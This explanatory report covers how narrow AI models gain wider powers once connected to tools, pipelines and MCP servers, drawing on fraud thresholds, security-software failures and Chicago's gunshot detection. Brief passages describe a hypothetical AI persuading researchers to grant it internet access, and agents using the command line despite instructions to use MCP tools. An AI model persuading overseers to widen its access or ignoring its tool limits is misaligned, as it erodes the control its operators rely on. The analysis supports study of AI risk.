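# How narrow AI systems gain wider powers when they are connected to tools and automated pipelines

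## Narrow systems, nominal tasks and affordances

A narrow AI system is built for a single task or a few very similar ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives ranking search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples, and contrasts narrow AI with general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task. A system's nominal task is the job its owner describes it as doing, such as "score payments for fraud" or "label incoming issues".

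Assessors often judge a narrow system by how well it does its nominal task, such as how many frauds it finds or how many labels it gets right. In use, however, the system is usually connected to other software, which may act on its output by freezing accounts, sending messages, running commands or feeding other AI systems. A score or label then has effects that the nominal task doesn't include. This can happen without any change in the model, so describing it requires separate terms for the model and what it is connected to.

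### Models, systems and pipelines

A model is the program that turns an input into a prediction, a classification or text. A system is one or more models together with the other software that makes them usable. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5, a model that processes text, images and audio, and ChatGPT, a system that puts several models behind a chat interface and adds web access and links to other applications. One company's product can also include another company's system. For example, a firm might build a customer service chatbot on a supplier's general-purpose system.

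A pipeline is a chain of programs in which the output of one step starts or feeds the next without a person acting in between. The model may be a small part. In a bank, for example, one program collects the details of a payment, a model turns them into a score, and other programs act on the score. The people who trained the model may never have met the people who wrote those other programs.

The boundary of the system is less settled than these definitions suggest. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues propose one in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a January 2024 paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They include the model, the standing instructions that developers place before a user's message, and the databases from which the model retrieves text. They treat a web browser or a robot arm as something outside the system that it can access. Bengio and colleagues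 count web access as part of the system. Either boundary works if an assessor also examines what lies outside it.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that operate computers for their users, argues that a capable model becomes a consequential system at deployment, when someone connects it to real tools, sessions, permissions and users. Memory also matters, because information from one task can stay available to the system long after the task ends. The paper argues that the configuration can account for a large share of the risk, which would mean that two firms running the same model can face quite different risks.

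### Two kinds of narrowness

People call a system narrow for two different reasons.

A system can be narrow because its model can produce only one kind of output. A fraud classifier, for example, takes in the details of a payment and returns a number. No instruction will get it to write an email. Connecting it to a program that freezes accounts doesn't change its abilities, since it still only returns a number, but that number can now cause an account to be frozen.

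The other reason is that someone has given a limited job to a model with wide abilities, usually a large language model. A software company might tell such a model to label incoming issues and do nothing else. From outside, it can look just like a classifier that takes in an issue and returns a label. But the model can still write code and draft messages. If the company then lets it call other software, it can use those abilities in ways the job never required.

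*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a written job description confines a general model. The researchers gave 20 open-weight language models 21 single-purpose roles each, with instructions on what to handle and what to refuse, including anything outside the role's domain. They then asked the models in each role 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions unrelated to the job. In English, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-3.1 refused only about 25% of them. The larger Llama-3.3 refused about 70% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120B) about 80%, while the largest Qwen-3 model and Mistral (24B) refused more than 99%.

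An assistant that answers a chemistry question outside its role harms nobody, and the best models in the test kept to their roles almost perfectly on these plain questions, so the figures are poor evidence of danger. They better support the point that an instruction can limit a model's task without limiting its abilities. Even the models that refused were still able to answer. Sharkey and colleagues would class the refusal as a propensity, a tendency to show one behaviour rather than another. Their example is GPT-3.5, which usually declined to produce harmful content but produced it when users found a way round the refusal.

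Sources disagree about which AI systems are narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, gives image generation and protein structure prediction as examples of narrow capability. Bengio and colleagues list image generators as general-purpose AI. They also include models of protein structure, because researchers can adapt these to related problems such as designing new peptides. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in five steps instead of dividing systems into narrow and general. Their scale runs from mastery of one specific task to the whole range of human cognitive work. A cruder test, whether the model can produce more than one kind of output, is more useful for tracing what happens when someone connects a system to tools or pipelines.

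Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also separate generality from efficacy, a system's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal impact on it. They rate a Waymo self-driving car lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools on generality (level 2 versus level 3) but higher on efficacy (level 4 versus level 3). The car can do little except drive, but it is heavy, moves among people, and takes actions that are hard or impossible to reverse. They draw the same contrast between a financial adviser that can only recommend trades and one that executes trades worth millions of dollars, though both might run on the same model.

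Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale combines the strength of a system's impact with the kind of environment in which it acts. It recognises three kinds of environment: simulated ones, "mediated" ones where the system affects the world only through people, and physical ones where it handles tangible objects. A program that freezes bank accounts fits none of these well, since it neither acts through a person nor moves an object, so the scale has a gap where it matters most for pipelines. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scale as initial guidance and expect others to refine it. The gap does not undermine their underlying point that the same model's profile can vary hugely with its environment and tools.

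### Affordances and the three kinds of capability

Sharkey and colleagues define a system's affordances as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to it where it runs. Examples include internet access, a code interpreter, a robot arm and a large number of users. When one model's outputs serve as inputs to another, the second model is also an affordance of the first.

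Given this idea, the question "what can the system do?" has three answers.

- **Absolute capabilities** are everything the system could do given any affordances at all, whether or not it could ever get them from its present position. A trained chatbot that sits in cold storage, with no computer running it, is still capable of chatting in this absolute sense.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what the system can do right now, with the affordances it has. A model may have all the skill it needs to browse the web, but without an internet connection browsing is not among its contextual capabilities.
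- **Reachable capabilities** are what the system can do now plus what it could do with affordances that it could obtain from here. Sharkey and colleagues take GPT-4 as a model that might fail to add two six-digit numbers. If it can browse the web, it can find a calculator page and get the sum right, so six-digit addition is reachable for it without being contextual.

Whatever a system can do now is also a reachable capability, and every reachable capability is also an absolute capability. The addition example is out of date as a claim about language models, but it still shows how one affordance (a browser) can lead to another (a calculator) that nobody deliberately provided.

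Sharkey and colleagues describe absolute capabilities and affordances as orthogonal, meaning that either can change without the other. A language model training on a fixed body of text can only output predictions for that text, so its contextual capabilities remain tiny even as its absolute capabilities grow. Giving a finished model a web browser immediately lets it do more, with no change to its weights. Potential harm can grow with either absolute capabilities or affordances, so they propose audits for every expansion of a system's affordances as well as for new models.

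The independence of capabilities and affordances has limits, some of which Sharkey and colleagues point out. Highly capable systems are attractive to thieves and may become able to copy themselves elsewhere, so high capability may bring unplanned affordances. They also imagine a dangerous system that can interact with the world only through a terminal used by researchers. Its contextual capabilities are small, but if it can persuade the researchers to give it internet access, its reachable capabilities are large. Prompts and databases also blur the line between capabilities and affordances. According to the paper, a manual for hacking software in a model's prompt can give the system hacking abilities that the model lacked, so an engineer who adds a data source may be changing both the system's capabilities and its affordances.

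Later work from Apollo Research keeps this definition of affordances and adds the concept of permissions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) define permissions as the authorisations a system has to use its capabilities through its affordances. A system may be able to reach a social media site and read its posts without having permission to publish, or have permission to publish but no way to reach the site. They also consider the system's purpose and the environment in which it works. A system that transcribes archive documents for the military poses a different risk from one that takes part in targeting, although both work in a military environment.

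Other writers use the same words differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which sets out a framework for governing AI agents, uses "capabilities" only for the actions a system can carry out on its own with the tools it has, such as running code or modifying documents, and "affordances" for the system's components and design. A "capability" there is close to a contextual capability in the Apollo paper. Two risk assessments can therefore appear to disagree about whether a new tool adds to a system's capabilities when they only define the word differently.

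### Extending the idea to narrow models

Sharkey and colleagues wrote about extreme risks from the most advanced AI systems. They explicitly excluded smaller-scale harms such as bias, as well as risks from "systems with narrower applications", giving lethal autonomous weapons as an example. Applying their concept of affordances to a fraud classifier extends it to a kind of case they left out, so the extension needs its own justification.

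Much of it still applies. The definition of affordances is about a system's surroundings and does not depend on how capable the system is. The claim that affordances and capabilities are independent holds better for a classifier than for the systems it was originally meant to cover. A payment gets the same score whether the score goes into a spreadsheet or into a program that freezes accounts, and the classifier cannot talk an engineer into giving it more access.

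For a narrow model, there is almost no distinction between the capabilities it can reach and those it already has. It cannot seek out a tool such as a calculator. It gains new affordances only when people connect something to its output, so it cannot extend its own capabilities. The distinction still matters fully for a general model in a narrow job, because such a model may use one tool to get to another that nobody considered when they defined the job.

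Contextual capability also needs to be attributed with some care. When a classifier returns a score and another program freezes the account, it seems more accurate to say that the pipeline can freeze accounts and that the classifier's score determines which ones. A browsing model, by contrast, does the browsing itself.

### A fraud classifier in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a bank's fraud classifier scores 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It flags 900 of these, misses the other 100, and wrongly flags 4,995 legitimate payments.

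| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier performs respectably on its nominal task, finding 90% of the fraud and wrongly flagging only 0.5% of legitimate payments. Yet only 900 of its 5,895 flags, or about 15%, are correct. Legitimate payments so outnumber fraudulent ones that even a small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the classifier is right about 99.5% of payments, while a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9%.

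An assessor could calculate all of these rates without knowing what a flag does. If each flag adds a line to a list that an analyst reads the next morning, the 4,995 mistakes take up some of the analyst's time. If each flag instead freezes the customer's account within a second, the same mistakes cut honest customers off from their money every day. The bank could switch from the list to the freeze by changing the program that receives the flags, without retraining the classifier, and every figure in the classifier's test results would still be correct.

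## From a score to an automatic action

In the fraud example, four steps lie between a payment and a frozen account. First, the model returns a score, say 0.31. A threshold then turns the score into a yes or no. Any score above 0.25, for instance, counts as suspected fraud. Next, a rule determines the response, often using information that wasn't in the model's input, such as whether the customer's account had another flag that week. Finally, a program with permission to change accounts carries out the response.

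Only the first step involves machine learning, and the rest is settings and ordinary code. Whoever sets the threshold, or leaves the default in place, decides how many wrong actions the bank will accept.

### Setting the threshold

Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent. If the bank acts, it makes a mistake only when the payment is legitimate, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a needless action. If the bank does nothing, it makes a mistake only when the payment is fraudulent, and the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a missed case. Correct choices cost nothing in this simple version. Acting is cheaper when

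(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general formula that also allows for the costs of correct decisions. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so doubling them all leaves the threshold unchanged. The threshold can also fall well below one half, and Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

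Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank $200. Holding a legitimate payment for a short check costs $5 in staff time and annoyance, so a hold is justified only if the probability of fraud is above 5/205, or about 2.4%. Freezing an honest customer's account costs $300, so a freeze is justified only above 300/500, or 60%. If the score of 0.31 is a true probability, the bank should hold the payment but not freeze the account.

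If a bank changes what happens to flagged payments but forgets to adjust the threshold, the classifier in the earlier example still correctly flags 900 payments a day, wrongly flags 4,995 and misses 100 frauds.

| Response to a flag | Cost of needless actions | Cost of missed fraud | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $5 hold | $24,975 | $20,000 | $44,975 |
| $300 freeze | $1,498,500 | $20,000 | $1,518,500 |

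The classifier saves the bank about $155,000 a day when its flags trigger a hold, but the same flags cost more than seven times as much as having no fraud detection when they trigger a freeze.

The simple formula leaves out several things that matter in practice, including that a correct action may also be costly. Freezing a real fraud victim's account also blocks their bill payments. If a freeze costs $300 whether or not the flag is right, the bank should freeze only when p × $200 exceeds $300, which can never happen because p is at most 1.

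The formula also compares each action with doing nothing, but a bank usually has more than one action available. If a hold and a freeze would both stop the fraud, the hold is always better because it is cheaper. A freeze makes sense only if it prevents something a hold doesn't, such as further attempts by a thief who has the customer's password. If those attempts would cost $2,000, a freeze is better than a hold when the probability of fraud is above about 13%.

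Costs also differ between payments. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, refusing a legitimate one costs $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. At these values, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 40%, a $100 payment if it is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. A card-fraud example from scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, also bases the cost on each transaction's amount.

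A more treacherous assumption is that the score is a probability in the first place. The library's documentation notes that the theoretical threshold is safe only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the payments it scores at 0.3 really are fraudulent, and if the data are representative. (The same scikit-learn note gives the threshold for costs of 1 and 5 as 1/5. Elkan's formula gives 1/6.)

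Calibration can fail when the proportion of fraud in the training data differs from that in live traffic. This often happens because real fraud is rare, so developers add fraudulent examples to the training data or remove legitimate ones. Elkan proved how to correct the scores afterwards, provided that only the proportion of fraud has changed. Suppose half the training payments were fraudulent, but only 1 in 1,000 live payments is. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data but only 9 to 999 in use, a probability of under 1%. The bank should therefore hold payments that score above 0.96 and freeze accounts only above 0.9993. If an engineer calculated that accounts should be frozen above a 60% probability of fraud, but set the score threshold to 0.6, the system would freeze accounts over payments with as little as a 0.15% chance of fraud.

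### Speed, scale and reversibility

The threshold formula accounts for the harm from each error separately, but an automatic system makes many errors. The number of wrong actions is roughly the number of errors per hour multiplied by the hours that pass before someone stops the program. The harm from each wrong action depends on how long it stands and whether anyone can undo it.

The example bank's 4,995 wrong flags a day come to about 208 an hour. Suppose a faulty update raises the share of legitimate payments that the classifier flags from 0.5% to 5%. The system would then freeze about 2,080 honest customers' accounts an hour, and if the staff took three hours to notice, more than 6,200 customers would be locked out. A program that can lift all the freezes together would restore the accounts within minutes, but if support staff had to lift them by hand at 100 an hour, the last customer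 would wait more than 60 hours. Scale therefore makes each error worse as well as more frequent, unless the bank has automated the reversals as thoroughly as the freezes.

Banks often automate for speed, since a thief can empty an account long before an analyst reads a list. But a freeze that takes effect within a second leaves no time to catch a mistake, unless the bank requires a reviewer to approve it first. The bank can lift a mistaken freeze later, but that won't undo harm done in the meantime, such as a late rent payment.

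Software errors also tend to cluster more than a tired analyst's mistakes do, because a thousand copies of one program make the same mistake on the same input at about the same moment.

### Two failures of security software

Endpoint security software runs on individual computers. Its nominal task is to detect threats, but it can usually also delete files and stop programs. Some of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. Vendors update it frequently so that it can recognise new attacks. Two well-known failures began with such updates, for different reasons.

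On 21 April 2010, the security company McAfee released a routine set of virus definitions. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the updated scanner misidentified svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as a virus and removed it. Affected computers lost their network connections, and many restarted repeatedly. Because the computers were offline, technicians had to repair each one in person.

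The McAfee failure was a false positive, and the automatic response caused the damage. If the scanner had only displayed a warning, the same error would have puzzled users for a few hours. The case also shows the problem with using one threshold for every file. Wrongly deleting svchost.exe disables the computer, which is much worse than losing an old game, so the scanner should require far stronger evidence before it acts on a system file.

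The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 came from a software error rather than a misjudgement of this kind. CrowdStrike had sent its Falcon software new instructions for detecting one kind of attack. According to the company's analysis, the instructions referred to 21 input values but the software supplied only 20, and when it tried to read the missing one, it went outside the permitted memory. Because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the error crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already hit 8.5 million Windows devices. Many crashed each time they restarted, before they could download the correction, so staff had to delete the faulty file by hand.

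A more accurate detector, or a warning instead of automatic deletion, would have prevented the McAfee failure but not the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike would have limited its outage by sending the update to a small group of computers first, as it has since begun to do with this type of content, or by keeping the component that read the update out of the kernel. Neither failure depended on a learned model, so they are poor evidence of how often AI makes mistakes, but better evidence of the damage a mistake can do when a detector is automatically connected to a machine.

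### Gunshot detection in Chicago

ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, is meant to detect gunfire. Microphones on buildings and lampposts pick up loud noises, and machine-learning software classifies them and works out where they came from. A reviewer at the company checks each likely gunshot before the alert goes to the police. In Chicago, dispatchers then treated the alert as Priority 1, the same class as a 911 call about an imminent threat to life, and sent officers to search the area within 25 metres of the spot. The reviewer judged whether the noise was gunfire, but not whether the officers had something more urgent to do.

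In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) examined how this affected response times to other emergency calls. Chicago introduced ShotSpotter in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018, so they could compare the change in response times in districts that received the system with the change over the same period in districts that had not (a difference-in-differences design). They used about 3.6 million Priority 1 dispatches from 2016 to 2022, excluded ShotSpotter alerts, and controlled for the type of call, the district, the date and the hour.

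After ShotSpotter arrived, dispatchers took about a minute longer to find an available officer for a 911 call, an increase of 23%. Officers reached the scene about two minutes later, an increase of 13%. The chance that a call ended in an arrest fell by 9%, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point, because only about 3% of these calls led to an arrest to begin with. The drop came from calls unrelated to guns. In the version published in 2026, Topper and Ferrazares put the dispatch delay at 22% and leave the other two figures unchanged.

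ShotSpotter produced about 70 dispatches a day across the city. This doubled the number of gunfire reports needing a rapid response, though *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), which classes the case as "integration harm", describes it as a doubling of dispatches. An average district sent officers to about 73 Priority 1 calls a day, and ShotSpotter added about six alerts, or some 8%, in each district that had it. But the alerts took up roughly 75 hours of police time a day citywide, because officers spent about 20 minutes at each scene and, in later data, an average of more than three officers went to each one.

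The pattern of delays fits that explanation. Arrivals slowed by 17% on days when a district had fewer officer hours than its median, and by 8% on better-staffed days. On the morning and early afternoon shift, when alerts were fewest, the arrival delay was close to zero. Within districts that already had the system, each extra alert in a day was associated with an average of six more seconds to dispatch and eight more seconds to arrival. At that rate, six alerts a day would account for only about half of the total delay, so either the effect isn't a simple sum or something else contributed.

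Chicago also opened police support centres in many of the same districts, an average of 73 days before or after ShotSpotter started there, which could also explain the results. Topper and Ferrazares controlled for the opening dates and got similar results. About 45% of the arrival times are missing, probably because officers didn't report them, although the dispatch times are complete. Leaving out the ten districts that never had ShotSpotter also makes the results less precise. The dispatch finding therefore seems solid, while the arrival finding seems somewhat weaker.

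SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims*, addressed to an advocacy group in May 2024, had already denied the general charge that ShotSpotter slows 911 response. The company argues that 80–90% of gunfire never leads to a 911 call, so detecting it reveals a real need for police, and that dispatchers are right to put active gunfire ahead of less urgent calls. It also cites research from Winston-Salem, North Carolina, in which police reached ShotSpotter alerts almost five minutes faster than they reached gunfire reported by residents.

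The first part of this reply is a concession that alerts increase the demand for officers, which is the mechanism at issue. The point about less urgent calls doesn't answer the Chicago finding, which concerns calls in the same priority class as the alerts. Police could easily respond faster to gunfire and more slowly to a burglary or a beating. The size of the gain in Chicago is also disputed. South Side Weekly obtained police figures in which officers reached alerts more than two minutes faster than 911 calls, but it also reported a study of GPS data from patrol cars that found a gap of about ten seconds.

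Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024, which made it possible to test the effect of removing it. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that response times to Priority 1 calls then fell by 4.2 minutes in areas that had had the sensors, about twice the fall elsewhere. Subtracting the citywide improvement leaves about 2.2 minutes. In SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, chief executive Ralph Clark objected that the analysis compared a summer with a winter, left out gunshot calls, and used much quieter neighbourhoods as controls. Robert Vargas, who wrote the analysis, said it was not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). The seasonal objection is a good one, but it has less force against Topper and Ferrazares, who compared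 districts on the same dates over seven years.

ShotSpotter may also have a large benefit. Hecke (2026), in *Study: ShotSpotter may have saved 49 lives a year in Chicago*, reported on a working paper covering more than 41,000 shooting victims. Victims in areas with ShotSpotter were less likely to die than victims in nearby areas without it. The difference could amount to 49 lives a year, though the researchers do not regard the finding as conclusive. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in the number of gun victims, which is compatible with this result because ShotSpotter could help wounded people survive without preventing any shootings. They also found that police took 69 seconds longer to reach calls for emergency medical services, where ambulance crews may have to wait for officers if the scene is unsafe. Nobody has yet weighed the lives saved against the lives put at risk.

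The city may soon face the question again. Voters backed a return of gunshot detection in November 2026 (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). Later that month, the City Council gave officials 30 days to award a contract to replace ShotSpotter or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

In the threshold formula, the harm from a dispatch depends on how busy officers are. Sending them to a harmless bang does little harm when they are idle, but much more when the next caller has to wait for them. Even a correct alert takes them away for 20 minutes. Topper and Ferrazares roughly estimate that Chicago would have needed 36% more officers to cancel out the arrival delay. Without those extra officers, a dispatch rule could at least depend on how many are free, sending them to a doubtful alert on a quiet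 morning but not on a busy Saturday night.

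## Tool calls and connectors

In a scoring pipeline, engineers decide in advance what each output will trigger. A flag on a payment can trigger only the actions written into the rules, such as a hold or a freeze. When a company connects a language model to tools, the model chooses the action and its details, and ordinary software carries it out.

### How a tool call works

A language model produces text, which changes nothing on its own. A tool call is text in a fixed format that the surrounding program treats as a request. The steps below follow *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Suppose a software firm wants a model to label incoming issues and gives it one tool that reads an issue and another that adds a label.

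1. The firm's program sends the model its instructions, the number of the new issue and a description of each tool. A description consists of a name, such as `add_label`, a sentence or two on what the tool does, and a schema that lists the inputs it accepts.
2. The model replies with a structured request to run `read_issue` on issue 4312, and stops.
3. The program takes the issue number out of the request and runs the matching code, which fetches the issue.
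4. The program adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. With the issue's text now in its input, the model replies with a request to run `add_label` with the label "bug". The program runs that too, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a request.

The model receives only a tool's description and result, not the code behind it. If `add_label` also emails the customer and the description omits this, the model will send emails with no sign that it is doing so.

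The firm has control at step 3, because its own program can check a request, refuse it or hold it for a person to approve. But for some tools, including web search and a code-running service, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers. Several of these calls can run before the firm's program gets anything back, so the program can't intervene between them.

Each result becomes new input, so the model can use it to choose its next action. The issue's text, whoever wrote it, also enters the same input as the firm's instructions, which makes prompt injection possible.

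### What MCP standardised

AI models could call tools before the Model Context Protocol (MCP) existed, but each connection needed its own code. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* gives the examples of Google Drive, Slack and Figma, which each needed a separate integration. Connecting 5 AI applications to 20 services could require 100 connectors. In November 2024, Anthropic released MCP as a shared format in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Each application now needs one client and each service needs one server, so the same 100 connections take 25 pieces of software.

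An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools. The client, which is part of the AI application, sends a `tools/list` message and receives the tools' names, descriptions and input schemas. To run a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and inputs. Because the model can read the list, nobody has to retrain it or write a new connector to add a tool. Adding one may take a single line in a settings file.

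Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server may change the tools it offers over time and can notify clients when it does. A bot that passed a review with two tools could have five a month later without its owner having changed anything, unless the owner's software filters the list. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call, so software can follow the protocol and still run every call without asking anyone.

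The effort can be even smaller for an organisation. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's directory listed more than 950 MCP servers in July 2026, and that an administrator could authorise one for the whole organisation, connecting employees at their first login. The company put downloads of MCP's developer kits at over 400 million a month, a fourfold increase in the year. The Model Context Protocol project's blog (2026) gave a figure close to half a billion on the same day. Neither figure measures the number of users, because automated systems may download the same kit many times a day.

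Tool descriptions take up room in the model's input. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested an agent with catalogues of different sizes and found that the descriptions of 200 tools alone took up about 47,000 tokens (word fragments) each turn. With 2,000 tools, the descriptions no longer fitted and the agent couldn't run. When the agent instead called tools through code, it needed only about 14,000 tokens per task with the largest catalogue. The test used just ten tasks, so the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that the size of a model's input won't limit the number of tools for long.

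### Reading, reasoning and acting

A common way to sort tools is by purpose. The US standards agency NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, held a workshop with about 140 experts, and NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (August 2025) divides tools into three kinds. Perception tools read something, such as a database or web page. Reasoning tools help with analysis or planning, as a calculator does. Action tools change something outside the model, for instance by running code, posting to social media or making a phone call.

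Tools also differ in how much they reach. A narrow tool works with one service in a few set ways, while a general tool gives access to an open-ended environment such as the web or a whole computer. Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute combines the two distinctions. The examples here come from Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*

| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
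| Narrow | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Work through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| General | Search the internet | Check any website for accessibility | Operate a computer with mouse clicks |

The action column includes everything from adding a label to an issue to deleting the repository that holds it. NIST offers a second scheme, which separates read-only tools from those with constrained or full write access, and trusted environments from untrusted ones. Workshop participants suggested also considering whether an action can be reversed. These distinctions matter more to an assessor than the number of action tools.

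### What one general tool adds

The tool `add_label` can only add labels. Now suppose the firm's labelling script runs from a command line, and a developer gives the bot command-line access so that it can run the script. The bot can then read and delete files, install software, contact other computers and write new scripts, each of which works as an unlisted tool. Its instructions still cover only labels, but the bot is now limited only by its compliance with them and by the command line's permissions.

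A browser has a similar effect for anything with a website. Stein points out that the risks of a tool for transferring cryptocurrency are clear, whereas a browser can download either a file the job requires or malware. Approving a browser therefore does little to determine what the agent will do with it.

General tools are also among the easiest to add. Anthropic publishes ready-made definitions for a command line, a text editor, a browser and desktop control, and has trained its models on them. The models call these tools more reliably than custom versions that do the same thing, so a developer in a hurry has a good reason to choose a general tool.

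Agents given both MCP tools and a general command line don't always keep to the narrower MCP tools. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared seven sets of agent software on one programming task. Two of them had no MCP client, yet completed every run in the main comparison with ordinary command-line tools. Where the researchers checked which tools the agents had used, only 6 of 21 runs stuck to the MCP tools provided. One task can't show how common this is, but *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behavior on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, where GPT-4.1 and o3 often used the command line despite clear instructions to use MCP tools.

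### Two tools together

In that example, an agent in a simulated software company has to message a colleague. The messaging tool it finds requires a username, but the agent has only the person's name, so it searches for a second tool that looks up usernames.

Suppose the company has 400 employees and the agent's instructions include three usernames. With only the message tool, the agent can write to those three people. With only the lookup tool, it can find anyone's username but contact nobody. With both, it can write to all 400. A reviewer who considered the tools separately might approve the lookup tool at once because it only reads, even though adding it lets the agent message 400 people instead of three. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, messaging the other 397 was neither a contextual nor a reachable capability until someone connected the lookup tool.

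Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impractical, since 20 tools form 190 pairs and 200 tools form 19,900. Most pairs do nothing of interest, so reviewers should look for those in which one tool returns something the other needs. They can often find these in the schemas, for example by checking which tools return a username and which accept one.

How a bot combines tools also depends on its model. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found that stronger models such as GPT-5 frequently worked out the missing step from a tool's inputs, while GPT-4.1 often searched for a second tool only after an error message. Replacing a bot's model can therefore lead it to use a combination of tools that was already available.

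### What public tools allow

The largest study of agent tools covers 177,436 of them, created between November 2024 and February 2026. To find them, Stein collected MCP servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, helped remove documentation, unrelated code and other false matches from the 73,338 candidates, leaving 19,388 servers. The same model then sorted the tools by purpose, generality and the kind of work they supported.

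Stein estimated use by matching 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools, to download records from two large software registries. The share of action tools in these downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among servers published by registered companies. Action tools made up 36% of all published tools and perception tools about half, so developers were downloading action tools far more than their number would suggest.

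Much of the rise came from tools that operate a browser or a computer. Demand shifted towards general-purpose tools, which grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, while the general-purpose share of published servers stayed near 21%. Servers that can act made up 94% of general-purpose server downloads.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools supported occupations with medium stakes, such as systems administration. Finance was an exception, with more action tools than its high stakes would predict. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. AI is also helping to build the tools, and the share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% to 62% over the same period.

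The download figures count installations of servers, not calls to tools, and Stein treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server has one tool that reads pages and nine that click or type, each download counts as 90% action, even if the person who installed it only uses it to read. The shift towards browser and computer tools is probably real, but the headline figure of 65% doesn't measure how much of what agents do is action.

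The labels also vary in reliability. Human validators agreed with the model on 81% of labels for perception, reasoning and action, but on 72% for generality, where agreement beyond chance was only fair. The nine-point growth in general-purpose tools is therefore the less certain finding. The counts also leave out private tools, remotely hosted servers and ready-made connectors in chatbots. Stein cautions that the counts may mostly reflect what developers try out rather than what runs in routine production.

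This matters for bots with a single job, such as answering customers or sorting support tickets, because companies often build these bots' tools privately. The public data groups customer service with business management and finance, in a category that made up 14% of servers and 5% of server downloads. The study doesn't record what job each agent had. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents limited how long they ran unsupervised, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. That limits long chains of action, but an agent could still look up a username and send a message, which takes two steps.

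### Measured effects on a fixed model

Researchers can measure what tools add by giving the same model the same tasks with and without them. OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop software, has become a common test for this. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) added 158 MCP tools to it and let the model choose at every step between a tool and the mouse and keyboard. Two later studies ran similar comparisons and got mixed results. *ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing models before training its own, and *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of one small model, only one of which writes out its reasoning first. The table shows selected results as the percentage of tasks completed in up to 50 steps.

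| Study | Model | Mouse and keyboard only | With MCP tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 27.2 |
| Jia and colleagues | OpenAI o3 | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Jia and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 47.7 | 43.5 |
| Hu and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.9 | 48.4 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 30.5 | 34.5 |
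| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, non-reasoning | 25.4 | 19.5 |

Tools roughly doubled the scores of two models and lowered those of others. Claude 4 Sonnet scored higher with tools in one study and lower in another, though the two studies used somewhat different sets of tasks. These models are all well behind current ones, so the effect sizes are dated.

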